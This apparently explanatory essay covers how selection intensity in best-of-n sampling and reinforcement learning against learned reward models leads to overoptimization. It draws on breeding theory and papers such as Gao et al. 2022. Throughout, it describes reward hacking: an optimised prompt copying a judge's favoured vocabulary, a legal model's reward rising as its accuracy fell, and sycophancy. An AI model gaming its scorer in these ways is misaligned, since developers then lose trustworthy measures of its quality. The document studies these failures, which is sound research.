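# How selection intensity in training pipelines shapes the strategies models acquire

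## What selection intensity means and how to measure it

In machine learning, as in breeding, selection means producing several variants, scoring them, and keeping those that score best. Suppose a person asks a language model to summarise a news article. The model writes sixteen summaries, and a second model, trained to predict which summaries people prefer, scores each one. The user sees only the summary with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, and here n is 16.

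Developers of AI systems select at many other points. They sample answers and train a model on the best ones, continue the most promising of several parallel training runs, and build several models but publish the results of one. Breeders select cattle and maize in much the same way, and natural selection works without a breeder. Each case involves a proxy score, which is the number used to decide what to keep, and a true score, which is the quality the proxy stands in for. A pipeline can keep half of what it generates or one part in a thousand. The question is whether keeping a smaller, higher-scoring share systematically favours strategies that are narrow or that exploit the scoring. A strategy here is any settled way of behaving, such as a style of answer, a trained model's habits, or an animal's conduct towards its neighbours.

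### Narrowing and exploitation

Narrowing is a loss of variety among the outputs, models or strategies that remain after selection. An exploitative strategy raises its own score through a flaw in the scoring or at the expense of others. Narrowing and exploitative strategies often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone.

Loss of variety and flawed scoring can occur separately. If developers train a model to solve equations with a checker that never errs, but keep only the shortest correct solutions, every solution may come to use the same method. The model then loses other methods that some later problem might need. When a scorer instead gives extra points for length, a model can pad poems, recipes and legal advice in many different styles without losing variety.

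*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports exploitation in a working system. An automated search for better instructions to a model found wording that copied the vocabulary favored by its judge, another model. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at its actual job, identifying defects, stayed flat. Exploitation can therefore occur without overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

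Researchers who work on genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions to a problem by scoring, copying and altering candidates, have long measured the loss of variety separately from the rise in average score. Blickle and Thiele introduced the "loss of diversity", the share of a population that leaves no copy after selection, and *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* covers its expected value. Both measures are needed because two selection rules can raise the average score equally but leave different amounts of variety. Cantú-Paz makes this point in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* and warns against comparing rules by selection intensity alone.

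### Selection intensity

The steepness of one selection round, meaning one cycle of producing, scoring and keeping, has a standard measure. Selection intensity is the amount by which the average score of the kept variants exceeds the average of all the available ones, in standard deviations:

i = (average of the kept − average of all available) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores before selection. The measure comes from breeding, and Walsh and Lynch, in the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, show why breeders divide by σ. One breeder keeps the top 5% of a herd and another the top 25%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the kept animals stand 2.06 and 1.27 standard deviations above their herds' averages. But if the second herd happens to vary twice as much, its raw gain is the larger one (2.54 against 2.06, in the first herd's units), although the second breeder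 was much less choosy.

For best-of-n sampling, the selection intensity is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cantú-Paz gives this result for "tournaments", in which a genetic algorithm picks a few candidates at random and keeps the best. Best-of-n is a tournament among n outputs. If selection instead keeps the top share p of a large pool, the intensity is φ(z)/p, where z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point.

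| Rule | Selection intensity (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling on intensity, √(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |
| Top quarter of a large pool | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.67 |

Selection intensity grows slowly with n, the number of draws. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 takes more than sixty times the computation but less than doubles the gain. Keeping the best of each group of four and keeping the top quarter of all variants both retain one variant in four, but the first selects less intensely because a group may contain no strong candidate and its best member is still kept.

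The table's other columns concern KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Intensity describes only the scores; KL divergence describes the model's behaviour as a whole. To compute it, take the outputs that selection returns, ask of each how many times likelier selection has made it, and average the logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. The usual formula for best-of-n is

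KL = log n − (n−1)/n

and it follows from a short argument. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so the very best outputs become n times likelier and poor ones almost vanish. The average of the logarithm of that density is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n.

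Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model answers only 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the scorer prefers 1. With a thousand draws, the selected answer is practically certain to be 1. The actual divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many draws are taken, but the formula gives 5.91 for a thousand. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that n draws will hardly ever contain the same one twice. This is usually true of free-form answers of a paragraph or more, but not of multiple-choice answers.

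Steepness and divergence constrain each other. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the average gain in score is at most √(2σ²·KL) whenever the original scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's. Dividing this bound by σ gives the table's last column. No algorithm can exceed the bound, which applies to best-of-n and to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error towards a higher score. Best-of-n comes close to the bound, but the top-quarter rule falls well short. It gains 1.27 standard deviations for 1.39 nats, while taking the best of ten would gain about 1.54 for the same divergence. Neither steepness nor divergence measures whether the outputs that became likelier are good ones, since a model could move two nats by writing better summaries or by flattering more.

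### The breeder's equation

So far selection has lasted one round. What carries over to the next depends on heredity, and breeders have a formula for that too:

R = h² · i · σ

The response R, which is the change in the average from one generation to the next, equals the selection intensity i times the heritability h² times the standard deviation σ. The product i·σ is the gain among the selected parents, and h² is the fraction of that gain their offspring inherit. Jay Lush popularised the equation in 1937, though elements of it go back to Karl Pearson in 1903.

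Walsh and Lynch give an example in which a trait averages 30 in the population and 37 among the chosen parents, with a heritability of 0.3. Given this difference of 7, the next generation's average should rise by 2.1, to 32.1. But the most extreme parents have the fewest offspring, and weighting each parent by its number of offspring cuts the difference to 4.7 and the expected increase to 1.41. The strength of selection in a round therefore depends on how much each winner contributes afterwards as well as on who wins. The same is true of a training set in which some winning answers appear more often than others.

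The equation also shows that selection, however intense, produces no response once candidates no longer differ in anything they can pass on. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* describes the limiting case, in which there is no genetic variation. The selected parents still score above average because of luck and differences in their surroundings, but their offspring gain nothing. Selection among clones approaches this limit quickly. Walsh and Lynch note that a clone passes on its entire genome, so the first round of selection among clones produces at least as large a response as selection among sexually reproducing animals. After a few rounds, however, only a handful of types remain, and only mutation creates new ones. In genetic algorithms, this problem is called premature convergence, which means the population becomes uniform before it has found a good solution.

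Steeper selection makes the population uniform sooner, which is harmful only if the search is unfinished. Cantú-Paz tested his calculations on a simple problem in which strings of 500 binary digits are scored by their number of ones. The expected number of rounds until the population becomes uniform is inversely proportional to intensity, so selection by pairs needs about 62 rounds and keeping the top quarter needs about 28. With the 500 strings he used, the population reached the best possible string in all cases. Steep selection becomes dangerous in small populations, because a useful digit can disappear from every surviving string before selection has had time to favour it.

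### What plays the part of heredity in a training pipeline

When a company uses best-of-n sampling to answer its users, selection does not change the model. The chosen summary gets the full gain of 1.77 standard deviations, but the model's response, in the breeder's sense, is zero. A single best-of-n call can still exploit a scorer, as Wahi points out, because an output that the scorer overrates only has to appear among the candidates. Information accumulates across calls only if somebody adjusts the procedure based on earlier results, for instance by changing the number of draws or rewriting the judge's instructions.

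Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, makes the winners' traits heritable. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample outputs, keep those that pass or win, and train the model to imitate them. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its later outputs tend to share the winners' traits. Meta did this with Llama 2, an example cited by Beirami and colleagues. Heritability here means how faithfully the model learns to reproduce what won, and it can differ from trait to trait. A model may pick up a winning answer's tone more readily than its correctness.

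Population-based training trains many copies of a model at once and periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Because it copies the weights directly, inheritance is nearly perfect, as in cloning, and new variety has to come from the alterations and from further training.

### Four quantities that vary between cases

These pipelines also differ in the number of rounds, which matters at least as much as the steepness of each round. One round of best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations. Four rounds of best-of-2 gain 2.26, if each round starts from the average of the last round's winners and the variants differ as much as before. Several gentle rounds can therefore produce a larger change than one steep round, and somebody who looks only at the final model may mistake the effect of repeated selection for the effect of steep selection.

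Another quantity is the time until the scorer measures fitness. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* (Covarrubias-Pazaran, Martini and colleagues, 2021) divides the breeder's equation by the length of the breeding cycle and advises crop breeders to choose parents after the first one or two stages of field testing. It also calls for better data at those stages, since quick measurements are often poor. For a trained model, early measurement carries a more specific danger than noise, because a scorer that stops early counts a strategy's immediate benefit and misses any harm that comes later.

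The remaining quantity is the error in the score, and its form matters more than its size. Wahi notes that a constant error does no harm, because a judge who adds ten points to everyone's score still ranks everyone correctly. Random noise reduces the gain from selection. If the proxy score has a linear relationship with the true score and a correlation of 0.5, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 16 has a true score 0.88 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the top candidate out of 1,000 is 1.62 above. The gain in proxy score is twice as large in both cases, but selecting from 1,000 still gives the better result.

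Breeders face this trade-off when they decide how often to measure each animal. In an example from Walsh and Lynch, a breeder who can afford 500 measurements and needs 50 parents may measure 500 animals once, for a selection intensity of 1.75, or 100 animals five times each, for an intensity of 0.79. If a fifth of the variation between measurements reflects lasting differences between animals, measuring 100 animals five times yields only about three quarters of the response from measuring 500 once. Noise alone is therefore a weak reason to avoid intense selection. Errors are more dangerous when they reliably give some poor variants high scores, because the relationship between score and quality is then no longer linear.

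### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that steep selection is itself the cause of harm. It narrows a population even when the score has no flaws, because a population descended from three winners has less variation to draw on than one descended from three hundred. Steep selection also tends to pick outputs that the scorer overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most, an effect known in economics as the winner's curse. The more candidates a pipeline draws, the more likely it is to include a rare output that the scorer badly overrates, since even a scorer that is reliable on ordinary outputs may have had no exposure to anything similar. If this hypothesis is right, developers could keep an imperfect score and avoid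 most of the damage by selecting more gently.

The other hypothesis is that the problem lies in the score. On this view, harder selection only produces sooner what the score already rewards, and gentle selection would get the same result after more rounds. If the proxy score ranked variants correctly, harder selection would only make them better. Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible courses for the true score as selection gets harder: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy and true scores are related. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* also starts from the premise that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the proxy score. Developers who accept this view should focus on better scoring, and could then select as hard as they liked.

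A small calculation by Wahi shows that the effect of selection intensity depends on which outputs the scorer overrates. It uses an imaginary model with five possible outputs and an average true score of 0.31. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n selection raises the average true score to 0.68 at eight draws. With more draws, the score falls towards 0.10 because the worst of the overrated outputs is chosen more often. In this case, selection intensity determines whether selection helps or harms. When the scorer instead overrates a bad output that the model already produces half the time, even best-of-two lowers the true score to about 0.18, and no larger n improves on the original average.

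The hypotheses' predictions differ most when two pipelines make equal progress on the same proxy score, one in a few steep rounds and the other in many gentle ones. If steepness causes the problem, the steep pipeline should end with less variety or a lower true score. If the proxy score causes it, the two pipelines should end up about the same, and correcting the score should help both.

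## Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest setting for studying the effects of stronger selection. It has only one round and doesn't train the model on the selected answer, so an experimenter can raise n, keep the scorer fixed, and measure how the true score changes. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give the chosen answers higher scores. Developers use these scores to pick among samples, as in best-of-n, or to train another model by reinforcement learning.

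The true score is harder to obtain, because having people judge the selected answers for many prompts and many values of n costs more than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Much of the later work on overoptimization builds on their experiment.

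### The 2022 experiment

The three researchers, all at OpenAI, took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote answers to a broad range of instructions, and in each of 100,000 pairs the answer with the higher gold score counted as the winner. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They deliberately made the proxies smaller than the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that using a much larger gold model imitates this.

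Gao and colleagues then optimised a model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model in many small steps, making answers with high proxy scores more likely. The researchers tracked the proxy score and the gold score throughout. They set the original model's average to zero and measured the gold score in standard deviations.

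One prompt was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws and a 12-million-parameter proxy, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the winner was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

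### Two fitted laws

On average, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the distance d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from n with the usual formula. The gain in true score, R, then followed

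best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the true score rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation eats into the gain. The square root is a natural scale here because the largest possible gain in any score grows with √KL, as Mroueh's bound shows. If the proxy were perfect, the best-of-n curve would be close to a straight line in d.

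Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying various shapes and keeping those that fitted best, not by deriving them from a theory. They concede that the formula for reinforcement learning must fail near the start, where its slope is infinite. Because a formula chosen this way could easily fail outside the data that suggested it, they tested the best-of-n law on new data. They had settled on its form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the true scores when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They had less success with the proxy score, which rose almost in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

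### Where the peak falls

The best-of-n law is a parabola, so its peak is easy to find. Written out, R = αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d = α/2β

where the gain is α²/4β. Past this point the true score falls, and it returns to its starting value at d = α/β, twice as far out.

With invented coefficients α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.25. That is a divergence of 5.06 nats, or n ≈ 430 draws by the KL formula.

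| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true score (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 430 | 5.07 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 20.25 | 4.50 | 0 |

In this example, the best of 60,000 answers is no better than the best of 16, although producing it takes 3,750 times as much computation. It is still much better than a single unselected answer, and a developer would need about 1.7 billion draws to lose the whole gain. With a curve of this shape, overoptimization by best-of-n wastes computation long before it makes the answers worse than they were without selection.

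For reinforcement learning, the slope of the law is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Because the ratio α/β is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way.

Gao and colleagues also used this law to estimate the value of replacing the scorer during training. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh human feedback before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k stages together gain

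d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is β·d·log k more than training with a single reward model over the same distance. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for ever-larger k. If it is even roughly right, though, a model can move just as far from its starting point with less damage, provided somebody keeps repairing the score.

### Better proxies, more data and larger models

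With the training data held constant, larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for all sizes, so small and large proxies differed only in how strongly β reduced the gain. These results support the view that the score causes the problem, since the same number of draws could be harmless with one proxy and excessive with another. They do not rule out steepness as a contributing cause, because for any given proxy, increasing the number of draws carried selection past the peak.

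Proxies of every size did barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. Guessing gives an error of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the threshold of about 2,000, more data raised the true score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold with less data, which surprised them. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so they thought it might be a quirk of their set-up.

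Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of the model writing the answers, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model began with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true score was also almost the same. The larger model therefore does not seem to have found the proxy's flaws sooner. The researchers warn against extrapolating this to models that can deliberately manipulate their scorer, which theirs could not.

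### Reinforcement learning against the same scorer

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true score. Its true score also peaked at a much larger divergence, and the peak was higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in KL to how each method moves away from the original model. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

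Developers often try to limit this drift by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, so that the model loses points for moving away from its original behaviour. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty worked like early stopping. Runs with a penalty stopped drifting sooner, but at any given divergence their true score was no better than without one. Their proxy score was higher, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

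These findings make KL divergence a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods select. A model can change in ways unrelated to the score. For example, if a model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always say "Sure", the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. That is more than best-of-4 produces, yet no selection for quality has taken place. Conversely, a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour a great deal.

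*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared summaries from best-of-n sampling with summaries from a PPO-trained model. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO model had moved further from the original model.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme, a model trained on legal questions by reinforcement learning. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. Those accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but in a test on 320 questions that compared the model before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats between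 steps 15 and 45, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. This comparison is only rough, because training software often logs the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) whereas the best-of-n formula covers a whole answer, which is another reason not to compare KL figures from different methods.

The gain in proxy score is a better scale for comparing best-of-n and reinforcement learning, since both methods optimize it. Measured in standard deviations, this gain is the selection intensity. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true score against proxy score, but some difference remained. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's true score, and only later overtook best-of-n.

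### A model in place of people

Most people would say that a sponge is the right answer to the riddle, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. The true score in all these curves comes from the gold model, so it includes that model's errors. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

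This could bias the result in either direction. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may have overrated some of the same exploitative answers. If so, the real decline could begin earlier than the curves suggest. But heavy optimisation also pushes answers towards the unusual, where the gold model's scores are least reliable, so part of the measured decline might come from errors in those scores. The labels were also cleaner than human ones, since the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one.

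Even at face value, the curve gives limited support to the idea that intense selection is harmful in itself, because more intense selection improved the answers up to the peak. The experiment measured only quality, so it cannot show whether the selected answers became more alike.

### What later experiments confirmed

The early rise in true score has held up well, including with human judges. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They asked how the average human rating changes when one gradually puts more weight on items with high proxy scores. For small divergences, they proved that the gain is approximately

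A√KL + B·KL

With d = √KL, this is Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n law that Gao and colleagues found by trial and error, with A as α and −B as β. The proof also shows that A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. If that standard deviation is 1, the hypothetical value of 0.9 for α corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.64.

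Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70%, with smaller errors than a formula without the B term. But they checked the law only up to 0.1 nats, about half the divergence of best-of-2. A negative B means that gains are starting to level off, and they explicitly do not treat it as a forecast of decline. They also ran a small experiment in which they trained a model instead of reweighting existing items. The gain, measured with a separate reward model, was about half of what the ideal reweighting would give.

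The effect of data now has a law as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 draws. They derived an upper limit on the gain from any policy that relies on M comparisons and stays within a divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

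Here σ is the standard deviation of the true score and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. However hard a developer selects, the result cannot be better than picking the best of the relevant answers among those 2M. Limited data therefore effectively caps the useful number of draws, and ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many draws.

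Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that each proxy reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The square root fitted the data clearly better than log M for the two larger proxies, but only slightly better for the smallest. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Since the curve fits well from 600 comparisons upwards, the threshold of 2,000 in the 2022 experiment was probably specific to the older models. However, the true score again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

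Evidence on the downturn is more mixed. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in models trained by PPO without a KL penalty, but the judge was again a gold model rather than people. For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020, using up to 2,048 draws, that the decline depends on the scorer. Summaries selected by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, got worse with much less optimisation than those selected by reward models.

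Mathematics and programming problems allow a stricter test because a computer can check the answers directly, without using another model as ground truth. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models from the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. As n grew, accuracy kept improving in some settings, levelled off in others and fell in still others. Even where it improved, it was often far below the share of problems for which at least one of the n answers was correct. The parabola of 2022 is therefore one of several possible outcomes, even with current reward models.

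Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models with up to 32 draws on five tasks: writing code, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring answers were less accurate than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. Thirty-two draws amount to only 2.5 nats, so these data would not show a peak at several hundred draws, like the one in the worked example. Gui and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on two sets of mathematics problems with up to 256 draws. When the reward models were given the question and answer in the normal format, accuracy still showed no statistically reliable decline. With one reward model, accuracy did decline when the model was given the answer without the question, peaking at 4 draws and falling by 6 percentage points at 256.

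The code results also differ in shape from the 2022 curve. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at 2 draws and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, selection reduced accuracy from the second draw onwards. The losses were 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B. Nemotron-340B has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest proxy of 2022, so size alone does not prevent these losses. For these three models, a smaller n would have reduced the loss, but only a better reward model or a single answer without selection would have avoided it.

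## When harder selection on a flawed score backfires

All the reward models in these experiments were imperfect, but extra draws kept helping with some of them, stopped helping with others, and did harm from the second draw with a few. Whether harder selection backfires therefore depends on the kind of error a scorer makes, and the simplest kind never makes harder selection harmful.

### Noise that disappoints but does no harm

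Suppose the proxy score S is the true score R plus an error ε that has nothing to do with R:

S = R + ε

If R and ε both follow bell curves, a candidate whose proxy score is s above average has an expected true score k·s above average, where

k = σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_ε²)

Here σ_R and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the true score and of the error, and k is the share of a high scorer's lead that is real. If σ_R and σ_ε are equal, k is one half, so half of any lead comes from error. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 then raises the true gain from 1.25 to 2.29 standard deviations, and the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain grows by the same amount.

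With this kind of error, more draws always mean more disappointment and always mean more quality.

The result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that good and bad candidates are equally prone to error. If either assumption is false, the result can fail.

### When extreme errors are too common

Gui and colleagues analyzed the case where the error is still independent of quality but has a different distribution. Their result requires the true score to have a maximum, as it does when answers are either right or wrong.

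In a pool where half the answers are right (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0), a very high score has two possible explanations: the answer is right and the error was large, or the answer is wrong and the error was one point larger. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the larger error is. On a bell curve, each extra point makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so at high scores the first explanation is overwhelmingly likely. Under a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, an error of 30 is almost as common as an error of 29, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality.

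The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right. Every error distribution has a scale of 1, except in the last column, where the error is twice as wide for wrong answers as for right ones.

| Score | Bell-curve error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) | Bell-curve error, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
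| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 73% | 53% | almost 0% |

The first three kinds of error affect quality differently as the number of draws grows. With bell-curve error, quality rises towards the ceiling, and with Laplace error it levels off. With heavy-tailed error, it first rises, because moderately high scores are informative, and then falls back to the average of an unselected answer. Heavy tails can thus cancel the whole gain from selection, but in the limit they do not push quality below that average.

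Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 draws. When the error followed a Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), the true score fell back at all six levels of correlation they tried between the proxy and the true score. A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true score was still rising at 512 draws, but the theory implies an eventual fall, so a rising curve does not rule out a decline with more draws.

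### Errors that depend on quality

In the table's last column, the errors follow a bell curve, but they vary little on right answers and widely on wrong ones. The highest scores therefore come mostly from wrong answers, even though right answers score better on average. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that, as the number of draws grows, the quality of the selected answers approaches the level at which the scorer's errors vary most. If that level is below average, enough draws make the result worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, the largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations.

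Ordinary tests of a scorer can easily miss this fault. In one of the failing simulations, the scorer still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Such figures average over the whole range of answers, but best-of-n mostly returns answers from the top of the ranking. The winner comes from the top 1% of all possible answers 4% of the time with 4 draws and 47% of the time with 64.

### A rare flaw that more draws uncover

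A scorer can also be accurate on almost everything and badly wrong about one rare kind of output. If a model produces such an output with probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model produces a flawed output with probability p = 0.001 on each draw, the chance of getting at least one is 0.4% with 4 draws and 63% with 1,000. If the scorer ranks the flawed output above all others, best-of-n returns it with the same probability.

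Suppose the scorer ranks all other answers perfectly and the flawed output is 2 standard deviations worse than average. Selection then raises the expected true score by 1.02 standard deviations with 4 draws and 2.08 with 100, but lowers it by 0.07 with 1,000. More draws improve the best unflawed answer only gradually, while the risk of selecting the flawed output at first grows in proportion to the number of draws.

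The same arithmetic makes it hard to correct a flawed scorer by checking ordinary outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with one good output and K bad ones whose combined probability is small. The scorer overrates every bad output, and each expert label corrects the score of only the output labelled. By the paper's formulas, if 100 bad outputs have a combined probability of 0.001, then with 95% probability even 71,000 labels on ordinary outputs leave enough errors for strong training against the score to make bad outputs dominate. About 1,500 labels are enough to prevent this if the experts label outputs from a distribution built around a model already optimised against the flawed score, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

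Real scorers generalise from one labelled example to similar ones, so the gap should be smaller in practice. But Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Correcting the judge with targeted samples reduced the exploitation, but ordinary samples did not.

### Four regimes, and when they apply

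Khalaf and colleagues tried to establish which curves are possible at all. Their theorem covers any selection method with a single setting that makes it stricter, such as n in best-of-n, and has three conditions:

1. A stricter setting must shift probability towards higher proxy scores across the whole range. Formally, for settings n₁ < n₂ and scores u₁ < u₂, the probability densities must satisfy p_n₁(u₁)·p_n₂(u₂) > p_n₁(u₂)·p_n₂(u₁).
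2. The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the setting must be continuous in its score and increase with it. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u, where u is the output's rank from 0 to 1.
3. The true score must be bounded and non-negative.

According to the theorem, as selection gets harder, the average true score either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which of these happens depends on how true quality changes with proxy rank at the two ends of the ranking.

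| Course as selection gets harder | True quality near the bottom of the proxy ranking | True quality near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Gain, then loss | Rises | Falls |
| Loss, then gain | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate loss | Falls | Falls |

The third course would arise, for example, if a scorer rated ordinary answers inaccurately but excellent ones accurately. A developer who tested selection from only a few samples would wrongly conclude that it does harm.

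However, the theorem fails as stated because its third condition is too weak. Suppose the right answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking, plus the top 0.01%, and all others are wrong. Accuracy is then 40% with one draw, 60% with three, about 1% with a hundred and over 99% with 100,000. The curve changes direction twice, even though the true score is always 0 or 1.

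Gui and colleagues proved a correct version of the claim, that the best-of-n curve can have no more turns than a plot of average true score against proxy rank. The four regimes therefore cover every case in which that plot turns at most once. If the plot only rises, more draws never lower the average true score of the selected sample, however inaccurate the proxy's numerical scores are.

### One model, two scorers

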